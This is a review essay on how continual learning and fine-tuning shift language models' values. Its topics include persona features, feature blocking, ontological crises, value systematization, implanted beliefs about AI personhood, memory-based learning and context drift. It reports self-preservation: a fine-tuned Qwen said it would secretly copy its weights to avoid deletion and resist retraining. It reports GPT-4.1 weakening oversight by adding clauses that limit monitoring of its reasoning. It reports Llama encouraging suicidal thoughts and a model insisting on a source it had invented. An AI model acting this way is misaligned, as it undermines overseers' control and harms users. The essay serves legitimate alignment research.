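In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models made the models behave almost normally again. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

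Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are a simpler tool for the same purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a developer needs only a description of a trait, such as flattery, to generate two groups of responses and compare the activations:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The developer can then measure how far a model moves along this vector, or subtract a multiple of it to suppress the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to locate a model's usual character, the assistant, among the others it can play. The direction from those other characters to the assistant closely matches the main direction along which all the characters differ, which supports the idea that post-training selects one character from an existing range.

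According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), habits spread more widely when a model learns them in a role close to its usual character. A model that learns from its daily work would normally do so as the usual assistant. If this is right, bad habits could spread furthest when continual learning is deployed in the most natural way.

### How far the change can be reversed

One reading of these results is that knowledge and values are closely coupled, because a model can infer what kind of speaker it is from code, car advice or the names of birds. A developer therefore can't protect values just by keeping moral questions out of the training data. A more hopeful reading is that developers can look for the change and correct it, if it follows a few directions in the network.

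Early detection seems feasible. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although their behavioural test found no misalignment at that level. The test did find misalignment when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before narrow training can help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

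Correction can be quick too. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining it instead on the same amount of good health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming. But the model given health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code, so good advice on another subject may restore a model's general character without removing the original bad habit.

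Standard tests can also make a correction look more complete than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 20% of the data, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to answer inside a Python template. Training on ordinary conversations *after* the insecure code worked much better. After 10,000 of them, only 0.41% of answers in the template were misaligned, though this was still about ten times the rate without the template.

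It may be easier to stop training before the model's character changes. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment usually appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. This seems to conflict with *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which reports that ordinary changes to training settings can't generally limit how far a behaviour spreads without also limiting how well the model learns it.

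However, the relationship in that paper is a straight line only on a probit scale, which converts percentages into distances on a bell curve. On one such line, a model that shows the trained behaviour 93% of the time in the subject it was trained on would show it 0.6% of the time elsewhere. Raising the first figure to 99% would raise the second to 4.7%. Most of the spread could therefore come from the last few percentage points of learning, which early stopping would avoid. The same paper reports that training only the last three layers can reduce unsafe spread while the model still learns the task.

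### Blocking the features

A more direct method is to prevent training from strengthening the features that cause misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this mainly on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They identified 20 features in one layer by comparing the original model with one trained on bad financial advice, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = loss on the new task + λ × sum of (movement of each feature towards misalignment)²

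The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction past its level in the original model. Training can otherwise change the network freely.

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. An intermediate setting worked best across six subjects, cutting misalignment by an average of 93% while raising the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. The same 20 features worked for all six subjects. This is good evidence that different kinds of bad advice change a model's character in much the same way.

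The models still learned the task, which was to give bad advice. This is a harder test than most developers would face, because the researchers wanted the models to keep giving bad advice on one subject without behaving badly on others.

But when the researchers trained the model for more passes through the data, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. One explanation they considered was that the layers after the blocked one had changed to compensate for the block, but freezing those layers didn't prevent the return. Restoring the blocked layer's original activations while the model wrote its answers did remove the misalignment, so the harmful signal must have been passing through that layer in a form the penalty missed. A new search of the layer then found other features that could produce misalignment.

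During long training, the model had apparently developed the same character through other features. This is a serious problem for continual learning, because a model that learns while in use may keep training for as long as people use it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the long run and blocked the newly found features as well as the original 20, misalignment stayed lower throughout. A developer would probably have to keep searching for new features to block as the model learned.

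## When new beliefs change what the values recommend

A model that keeps its character through training can still act differently because it has learned something about the world. The assistant that began to recommend honey for a newborn's cough still put the baby's health first, but one false belief changed its advice. A harder problem arises when learning replaces the categories that the values refer to.

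### A goal that refers to the old picture of the world

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores how desirable each possible state of the world is. The rule refers to states in the agent's ontology, so if the agent adopts a new ontology, the rule may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms.

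The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that valued its inputs might learn to manipulate them.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. A map, φ, takes each state s of the new ontology to a probability distribution over the states o of the old one. The new state's value is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

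new value of s = Σ φ(o | s) × old value of o

For example, an agent that runs a greenhouse might recognise only two kinds of tomato plant, healthy ones worth 1 and diseased ones worth 0. It then learns that a plant can carry a virus without showing symptoms. If the map puts 0.8 of this new state on "healthy" and 0.2 on "diseased", the plant is worth:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The agent would rather keep this plant than swap it for one with a 75% chance of being healthy. The 0.8 measures how well the plant's new state fits the old category "healthy". The agent treats that fit as if it were the probability that the plant is healthy, even though it may be certain that the plant carries the virus.

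De Blanc chooses φ by comparing how the two ontologies behave. He also needs a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Starting from a new state, the agent could translate it into the old ontology, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new ontology predicts directly. The two ontologies should also agree about what the agent will see. He measures the disagreement with KL divergence:

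mismatch = Σ KL(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same terms with the ontologies exchanged

T₀ and T₁ hold the old and new probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, and the sum is over all actions. A₀ and A₁ hold the probabilities of each observation in each state. The best pair of maps minimizes the mismatch.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The method matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

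This goal was easy to translate because the agent could see when it had reached the end. If it had valued the third of the four old positions instead, the same map would have given the fourth new position a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about 0.5. The agent's designer might not have wanted this.

### When more than one translation fits

De Blanc's program searched for the best maps by making small improvements from random starting points. It found several solutions that no small change could improve, and he reported the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped at another solution could have ended up with different values.

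Even a perfect search would sometimes find more than one perfect translation. Suppose an agent looks after a painting and an exact copy, one in the gallery and the other in storage. It values having the original in the gallery at 1 and having the copy there at 0, and its only action is to swap them. If its new ontology also has two states that look alike, and swapping the pictures switches between them, there are two perfect translations. One preserves the goal, and the other makes the agent hang the copy. Both have a mismatch of zero, because the method compares only what happens and what the agent sees, and the difference between an original and a copy affects neither.

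People often value things for reasons that have little effect on an agent's predictions. For example, a patient may sign a consent form freely or under pressure, and the same operation and paperwork may follow either way. An agent could learn a better model of hospitals and stop distinguishing these cases without any of its predictions getting worse.

Some concepts carry over from one agent's model to another's more reliably than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that another agent's model contains enough information to recover a given concept of the first agent's. They assume that the agents make the same predictions about at least two parts of the world, and that each agent's concepts fully explain how those parts are related. The guarantee then holds exactly when the concept is also redundant, meaning that an observer can work it out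 from any one part alone.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, so you can measure it from any chunk, and once you know it, examining one chunk doesn't help you predict another. Any other model that explains why the chunks are related must therefore include enough information to recover the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds approximately when a concept only approximately meets these conditions.

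This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal, since temperature still exists in quantum physics. But many human values look less like temperature. For example, nobody can tell whether a family is thriving by examining any one member. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that an agent will use it.

Training gives current language models tendencies tied to the categories they have learned. The models have no written utility function and don't search for a map between ontologies when those categories change, and ordinary training doesn't check whether the tendencies carry over sensibly.

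### Many values become one

An agent can also reorganise its values without replacing its ontology. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo compares this with how scientists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The new theory is simpler and broader, and it gives clear answers where the old one didn't. Scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data. An agent revising its values has no such data, so Ngo thinks it balances simplicity against preserving its existing values, which he calls conservatism.

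On his account, utilitarians give up a lot of conservatism to get a very simple theory. Many other people systematise more modestly, for example by extending their concern for their neighbours to strangers.

Ngo worries that an AI might combine good and bad values into one that gives the good ones little weight. For example, training might teach a model to form emotional connections with people and to appear trustworthy even when it isn't. The model could come to treat both as ways of gaining influence over people. In a better outcome, a model that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

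Such a change might be invisible at first. A model that valued honesty for its own sake could come to value it only because honest behaviour serves another goal. Ngo notes that the model's answers need not change until lying becomes useful, and that even its internal representation of honest behaviour might change very little. This would be a serious problem for methods that protect values by limiting how far training moves a model's outputs, because the KL divergence between the old and new models could stay close to zero while the reason for the behaviour changed completely.

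Ngo also describes the opposite process. If a model values acquiring resources in general but trains only where money is available, it may come to value money alone. He suggests this narrowing could sometimes help. A model that behaves well only to serve a hidden goal might keep the good behaviour but lose the goal, because the goal seldom affects what it does.

A commenter on Ngo's post objects that an agent has no reason to make the switch. If it values three things and discovers a simple principle that explains them, it can use the principle as a shortcut and go on valuing all three. Someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute will still want that after learning what the whole machine does.

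Ngo replies that values are usually much vaguer than this. Before Darwin, people could see that animals suited their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was confused. Darwin's theory explained the idea and also changed it. Similarly, a person with rules against lying and causing harm may have no settled answer about what to do when the rules conflict, or even about what counts as a lie. A simpler principle supplies those answers, but it may change what the original rules mean.

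The reply is convincing about vagueness, and a language model's values are certainly vague, since it learns them from examples and general principles. But another commenter points out that an agent could instead deal with a conflict by adding an exception for the case at hand, as judges and chess players do, and end up with a finer set of rules rather than a single principle. Ngo observes that people rarely feel a need to systematise their taste in food. He also expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data and so need simplicity more. He accepts that the whole idea is speculative.

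### Whether an agent will question its goals

Systematisation might happen gradually through training, but an agent could also reach it by reasoning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose view of personal identity led him to a conclusion about what to value. He held that a person's identity over time consists only of psychological continuity, which implies that there is no sharp boundary between your future self and other people, and he argued from this that it is incoherent to care greatly about your own future and not at all about anyone else's.

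A model that always put its user's interests first could come to accept part of Parfit's view of personal identity. If it decided that the user at seventy was in an important sense a different person from the user at thirty, it might start protecting the seventy-year-old's savings from the thirty-year-old. Its principle would still be to serve the user, but its view of who the user is would have changed.

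Seth Herd makes the fullest case that capable language agents will reason about their goals in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*. His argument goes like this:

1. An agent that works on long tasks divides them into subgoals, and after finishing each one, it has to recall what the subgoal was for.
2. Recalling this takes it up a chain of goals that ends with the user's request.
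3. It can ask the same question about the request. Nobody has written down a precise answer, because the agent's highest goals exist only as tendencies in its weights.
4. An agent that misunderstands its goals may waste effort on the wrong things, so it has a practical reason to clarify them.
5. To do that, it may imagine situations far outside its training, such as having control of its own circumstances, and its trained values may give unexpected answers there.

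According to Herd, the agent might conclude that its goal is simply to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest as its creators intended. It might also conclude that harmlessness comes before everything else and requires it to force people to be safe.

The step from the user's request to the agent's highest goals is the easiest to dispute, because an agent could question its subgoals without questioning the request. Herd agrees that agents will usually stop at the request, but doubts that an agent that thinks a great deal will stop there every time. He also doubts that training on long tasks will keep agents from going further, because it rewards them for sticking to whatever goal they are given for the length of the task, and those goals vary.

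Another reply is that reflection may do no harm if the agent's character is good. Someone who is kind usually remains kind after thinking about ethics, and her kindness influences which arguments she finds persuasive. Subramani and colleagues think it plausible that reflection would never dramatically override deeply trained motivations. Herd accepts that a well-meaning model will tend to choose well-meaning goals, but thinks this is only one influence among several. Evidence that narrow training can change a model's character makes it harder to assume that the character will still be intact when reflection starts.

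*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, by Lucassen and colleagues (2024), favours agents whose good behaviour doesn't depend on reflection, partly because an agent with reflectively stable values would resist later changes to them. Its developers would therefore have to get the values exactly right. Herd sees a possible benefit in the same stability. An agent that realised its goals could change by accident might try to protect them, which would help if they were still good. But he now thinks it would probably examine its goals before protecting them, and so run into the original problem.

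Very little evidence bears on this dispute. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its highest goals. Lucassen and colleagues came closest by testing whether GPT-4-generation models moved sensibly from a subgoal to the goal above it. Herd also cites long conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive, but these are anecdotes, and the users may have encouraged the claims.

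### Teaching a model that some AIs are persons

Researchers can more easily test a smaller part of the argument, which is whether a new belief changes a model's moral judgements. In 2026, Juggins tested this on the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3, using synthetic document fine-tuning. The new belief was that in 2027 an imaginary research body, the Machine Cognition Consortium, assesses 14 advanced AI agents with long-term memory and concludes that 11 of them are moral persons, whose interests create real obligations for the people who use them.

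Juggins trained the model three times on 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, including news articles and patent claims. Most of the belief tests, which ranged from practical tasks to a debate, followed Slocum and colleagues. Nobody can yet know what the research consortium will conclude in 2027, so Juggins compared the implanted belief with an alternative in which the consortium decides that the agents are *not* persons. The score was the share of clear answers that supported the implanted belief.

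The model scored highly, about as well as earlier models had with plausible false facts. The original model also tended to accept the claim when Juggins put a description of it in the prompt. But the trained model seldom mentioned personhood unless a cue from the documents appeared, such as the year 2027 or "long-horizon", the documents' term for these agents. The trained model raised no moral objection when a user said they were going to delete an annoying language model, but once the user added that the language model was a long-horizon agent, it began to consider whether deletion might be like ending a person's life.

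Juggins tested whether the belief affected the model's sympathies by describing an AI that had taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet. The AI said it deserved the money because it had done degrading work, writing clickbait without pay. Another model wrote ten questions about the case and five variants of each. The original Qwen almost never sided with the AI, but the trained model did in 38% of its answers. When the original model's prompt included the description of the consortium's findings, it sided with the AI considerably more often than the trained model did.

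Juggins then used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model holds a long conversation with the model under test and another scores the result. The audit covered seven situations, with five attempts at each:

| Situation | Effect of the new belief |
|---|---|
| An interview about AI welfare | Large changes |
| Confidential evidence that AIs are being mistreated | Worse scores, but mostly because the model invented tool calls |
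| An alert that the model will soon be shut down | Little difference |
| A chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down | Little difference |
| An order to delete another AI's memory | Little difference |
| An AI that asks for unauthorised payment | Little difference |
| A choice between helping a human and helping an AI | Little difference |

In the interview, the model called itself a moral person and said it had legitimate grounds to object to retraining. In one conversation, it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion, and denied that this would be theft. But it said it would not disable the shutdown system, because that would undermine the operator's control. Asked about training that would remove its wish to preserve itself, it said it would resist by arguing and negotiating.

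This shows that a factual belief can change what a model says in one setting in alarming ways while hardly affecting what it does in others. The five situations where the belief made little difference all involved practical work, and some were direct conflicts between human and AI interests. A model that had fully integrated the belief should have recognised that it was relevant there too. The model tested may have known the fact but failed to recall it without a cue, which would fit the evidence that new facts often remain tied to the wording of the training text.

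The experiment tested only one belief in one model, and because some conversations with the original model failed, Juggins often had only four to compare with five from the trained model. The judge also marked the trained model down for fabrication because the model kept citing a consortium that doesn't exist. When the auditor challenged it, the model sometimes admitted that it had made the consortium up, then insisted again that it was real. Some of its bad scores therefore reflect the success of the training rather than a change in its attitude to humans.

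Juggins also didn't train a control model on the same number of documents with the opposite conclusion. That would help to show how much of the change came from the belief and how much from training on thousands of unusual documents. The broken tool calls suggest that the training did some general damage. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, Juggins hadn't mixed any ordinary web pages into the training data.

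A related experiment has better controls. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which it said it was conscious and had feelings but was still an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences the examples never mentioned. The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, a desire for more independence and persistent memory, and a dislike of having its reasoning monitored. Controls included a model trained to say it was not conscious and one trained to say it was a toaster.

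Some of the new preferences affected what GPT-4.1 did. When a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring. It did this openly and only when asked to contribute, and it remained helpful on tasks it said it disliked. The effects were weaker in two open models. Instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious generally had a much stronger effect than training.

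### Telling a new conclusion from a new value

These results have two possible explanations. The models may have come to value AIs more, or they may have already valued persons or conscious beings and learned that some AIs belonged to that group. Juggins raises this question without trying to settle it. One commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* prefers the second, simpler explanation for that experiment. On this reading, because people widely believe that conscious beings deserve moral consideration, a model that thinks it is conscious will conclude that it deserves privacy, autonomy and continued existence.

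A single decision can't distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a model must decide whether to delete an old AI agent. It thinks the agent is a person with probability p, gives harm to a person a weight of h, and expects a benefit of b from the deletion. It refuses if:

p × h > b

Suppose a model deletes an agent only if the benefit, b, is greater than the expected harm, p × h, where p is the probability that deletion causes harm and h is how bad the model considers that harm. With p = 0.01, h = 100 and b = 5, the expected harm is 1, so the model deletes the agent. If it learns something that raises p to 0.5, the expected harm is 50 and it refuses, even though its values are the same. It would also refuse if p stayed at 0.01 and training raised h to 5,000, because the expected harm would again be 50, but then its values would have changed.

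A developer could separate these cases by also asking how much the model would sacrifice to protect a human, whose personhood isn't in doubt. If h had risen to 5,000, the model would now sacrifice far more for humans too. If only p had changed, its decisions about humans would stay the same.

A model might instead have come to favour AIs as such, and questions only about humans would not reveal this. Juggins's imaginary report makes this testable, because three of the 14 agents failed the assessment. A model that had merely applied an old value to new information should treat those three much less generously than the other 11. Qwen's behaviour is hard to interpret here, because it applied the finding to itself even though the documents never stated that it had passed. It may have misremembered the finding or reasoned loosely from the criteria.

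Another useful test is to withdraw the evidence. If a doctor stops prescribing a drug because of a study, and the study turns out to be fraudulent, she should be willing to prescribe the drug again. If she had stopped because her values changed, the news would give her no reason to start again. The auditor gave Qwen something like this test by disputing that the consortium existed. In at least one conversation, Qwen admitted that its references were invented but still claimed to meet the consortium's standard for personhood. That is poor reasoning, but a confused model could behave this way whether or not its values had changed.

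The best available check is to give the original model the same information in its prompt. Its weights haven't changed, so it still has whatever values training gave it. In the bitcoin case, the prompted model sympathised with the AI more than the trained one did, which suggests that the 38% reflects what Qwen's existing values recommend once it accepts the claim. The comparison is imperfect because a model may treat a description in its prompt as a role to play. This is a bigger concern for the GPT-4.1 comparison, where the prompt explicitly told the model to act as if it were conscious.

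Juggins ran out of time and money before auditing the prompted model, so this check isn't available for the most troubling result. To get from the claim that some AIs are persons to secretly copying its own weights, the model also had to assume that it was one of those AIs and that its survival mattered more than being open with its operator. Qwen may have always ranked survival above openness without having occasion to show it, or training may have changed the ranking. Some of what it said closely followed the documents, which described agents with projects that no prompt or reward had specified.

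Measuring a model's beliefs from its internals could help, because developers would then have less to infer from its behaviour. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) applies several published truth-classifiers, which probe whether a model represents a statement as true, to open models that deny being sentient, and concludes that the denials are sincere. If Qwen's treatment of AIs had changed a great deal but a similar probe showed that its belief about AI personhood had barely changed, a change in values would be the likelier explanation. However, the probes in Slocum and colleagues' work may have partly detected unusual wording, and no comparable test exists for whether a model values honesty for its own sake or as a means to something else.

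A model's new conclusion can also follow from its values and still be unjustified, because the new belief behind it is false. Qwen accepted a major moral claim on the authority of an organisation that doesn't exist, which fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that the sources cited in synthetic documents hardly matter. Someone could therefore change how a model behaves by teaching it false claims, without changing its values.

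A model could reason soundly from a true belief to a conclusion that its developer won't accept. If some AIs were persons, a model with good values ought to treat them differently, but its developer might still want it never to copy its own weights. The developer would then have to train the model to follow that prohibition whatever it believes about its moral status. Such a rule would be less vulnerable to new facts than a conclusion that depended on them, but a model that reflected on its values could still examine the rule's purpose.

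## Whether keeping new information outside the weights avoids the problem

A developer who worries about retraining could give the model new information as text and leave its weights unchanged. Released models mostly work this way already, and O'Neill and colleagues' altered model used its invented facts far better when they were also in the prompt. But a model's behaviour depends on what it reads as well as on its weights, so avoiding retraining doesn't guarantee that its values are safe, especially when a long memory gives it a great deal to read.

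### How a model with fixed weights can learn

*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a simple scheme in which a model fills its context window with perhaps a dozen novels' worth of information while it works on a task. When it finishes, it writes a few short memories, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", which go into the context window of every later session. It also writes longer documentation of what it did and learned, and saves it to a disk where later sessions can look things up. Agents already do something similar when they summarize a full context window so that they can carry on.

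The post includes a rough budget. Suppose the window holds 1 million tokens and the current task needs 500,000 of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the remaining space lasts:

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and compress them.

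Writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and guess how that copy will interpret the notes. HunterJay has proposed, but not tested, using reinforcement learning to teach this skill before release. One copy would do a task and write notes, new copies would attempt other tasks with those notes, and the reward would depend on all their scores, minus a penalty for length. About a tenth of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes.

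The safety case for storing new information as text is strong. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that people can read a text memory, filter what goes into it and remove it if the agent's behaviour moves too far from what the developer tested. Deleting the whole memory restores exactly the model the developer released, but it can't undo anything the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

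### How much agents learn from their notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents improve with experience in six fields. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. An agent that learns these conventions needs fewer queries to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, making some of what the agent has learned wrong.

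To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its memory:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, would have a gain of 25%. The table shows some of their results:

| Type of memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
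| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

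Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The researchers conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did in most comparisons, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are several points wide.

Agents often held on to mistaken early beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The conflict between stability and plasticity also reappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using its own notes, was best at carrying knowledge over when a task changed but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4, given its whole history, learned within each stage of a task but carried almost nothing over to the next.

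Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights, so their results don't show that training would do better. Each of their sequences had only tens of problems, and developers have since released stronger models.

Other tests suggest that how much memory helps depends heavily on the tasks. In *SCLATE* (2026), all ten models scored higher on one benchmark with every type of memory than with none. But adding a dedicated memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared sequences of tasks built so that early solutions would be useful later with ordinary sequences that didn't guarantee this. On the ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agents perform worse.

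Notes about different kinds of work can interfere with each other, much as new training can interfere with old. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, studied an agent that repaired code. When it retrieved only notes from the same family of tasks, its average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In another experiment, with the tasks in random order, this sorted memory beat a shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory was slightly worse than never updating. However, the developer could fix the interference by sorting the notes, which is much easier than repairing weights.

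### What a model does with a fact in its prompt

A model may use a fact in its prompt without treating it as something it knows. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a labelled part of the prompt for the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3. On simple questions, the model acted on a fact without naming the prompt as its source in either its answer or its reasoning only 9% of the time. It sometimes went along with the facts, but it almost always mentioned where they came from. Its internal activity also suggested that it still represented them as false.

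The researchers then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the same labelled format. After training on 100 facts, the model accepted false facts it had not been trained on at a rate of 0.65. After 10,000, the rate was 0.86, and the internal signs of disbelief largely disappeared. But when challenged, the model still gave up these facts more easily than models trained on each fact separately.

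For many jobs, the untrained model's habit of attributing information to its prompt is useful. If a hospital's assistant attributes a dose to the new guidelines in its prompt, a nurse can check the guidelines. The trained version would mention its source less often, and anyone who could write in the labelled part of its prompt could change what it treated as true. These experiments used false facts, and a model should more readily accept true ones that fit what it has already learned.

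### Fields that didn't exist during training

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a context window can't support open-ended learning because language models perform poorly with a large body of connected ideas if nothing like it appeared in pretraining. A model can easily use a new hospital rota because its pretraining covered nurses, shifts and weekends. But if an AI spent the equivalent of centuries developing a new science, each new concept would depend on others that were also missing from its weights, and being able to look them up wouldn't replace having learned them.

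A commenter in the same discussion agreed that such an AI would probably need weight updates, but disputed what this would mean for its values. Byrnes thinks that a new field offers no human work to imitate, so training would have to reward results and would eventually produce an agent that cares only about results. The commenter replied that developers could keep training the model's character along the way, and that people interpret new experiences through their existing values and often notice when a subgoal is leading them away from those values. Byrnes answered that people's beliefs and desires are more separate than a language model's, and that an agent can't learn what to do in the world just by learning to predict it.

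His argument barely weakens HunterJay's proposal, which concerns job-specific knowledge and leaves general improvements to the next model. Most office work doesn't require centuries of new science. But under the proposal, developers still train new general knowledge into the weights at each release, with all the risks of that training. Text memory makes such training less frequent and gives developers time to test the result.

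### Whether the values stay put

A model with fixed weights responds to any given context in a fixed way, but a growing memory keeps changing the context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by asking models for their views before and after giving them something to discuss or read. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a view, much as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

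In the debates, two models argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a risky request. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures before answering questions on subjects such as gun control. The table gives the percentage shift in the models' stated views and actions:

| Model | Views after debate | Actions after debate | Views after reading | Actions after reading |
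|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

Grok 4, which was tested only on the reading and research tasks, had the largest shift in stated views after reading, at 27.2%. GPT-5's stated views shifted by only 1.7% after it did its own web research, a change that may be no more than the normal variation between two answers to the same question. In longer conversations, stated views tended to change early, while actions kept changing.

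These figures probably overstate how unstable the models' values are in general. The researchers chose risky requests on which the models disagreed, and a good argument should sometimes change a model's position. But it is harder to justify political choices that depend on which book the model has just read.

Stored preferences can also affect decisions they have nothing to do with. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of users' traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then tasks where those traits were irrelevant. An agent that remembers its user likes bargains might choose too short a backup period for medical records. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. Filtering memories for relevance didn't fully solve the problem.

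A model's character can also shift within a single conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2 70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* tracked the activations of three newer open models along the internal direction that separates the usual assistant from other characters. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and practical questions but moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. One conversation ended with Llama 3.3 70B encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the activations could move along this direction reduced harmful answers without reducing the models' abilities. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers"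 a model to its usual character.

Goals given in a model's instructions can weaken in a similar way. *Technical Report* (2025) reports that every agent evaluated for "goal drift" drifted to some degree in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. The agents seemed to rely more on copying earlier patterns as the context grew. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) attributes drift to accumulated context, outside pressure, and conflict between the instructions and the model's own values. If a model departs from its instructions because of its own values, that part of the drift is evidence that those values have survived.

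Starting a new conversation removes all of this drift unless something carries over, as it does with a persistent memory. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models had to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund, and they kept to this goal well even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift instead of correcting it. The same could happen under HunterJay's plan, in which each new model inherits its predecessor's notes.

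### Goals that spread between copies

If many copies of a model share a memory, one copy's notes can influence all the others. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that an AI could start out aligned and become misaligned through changes to its long-term memory. According to the summary in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, he expects some values to spread much more readily than others. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape the values of later copies, since copies that share its values would help it, while a copy that cares only about finishing today's spreadsheet has no such reason. Values that favor long-term influence would therefore tend to spread the most, and Mallen considers most of them dangerous.

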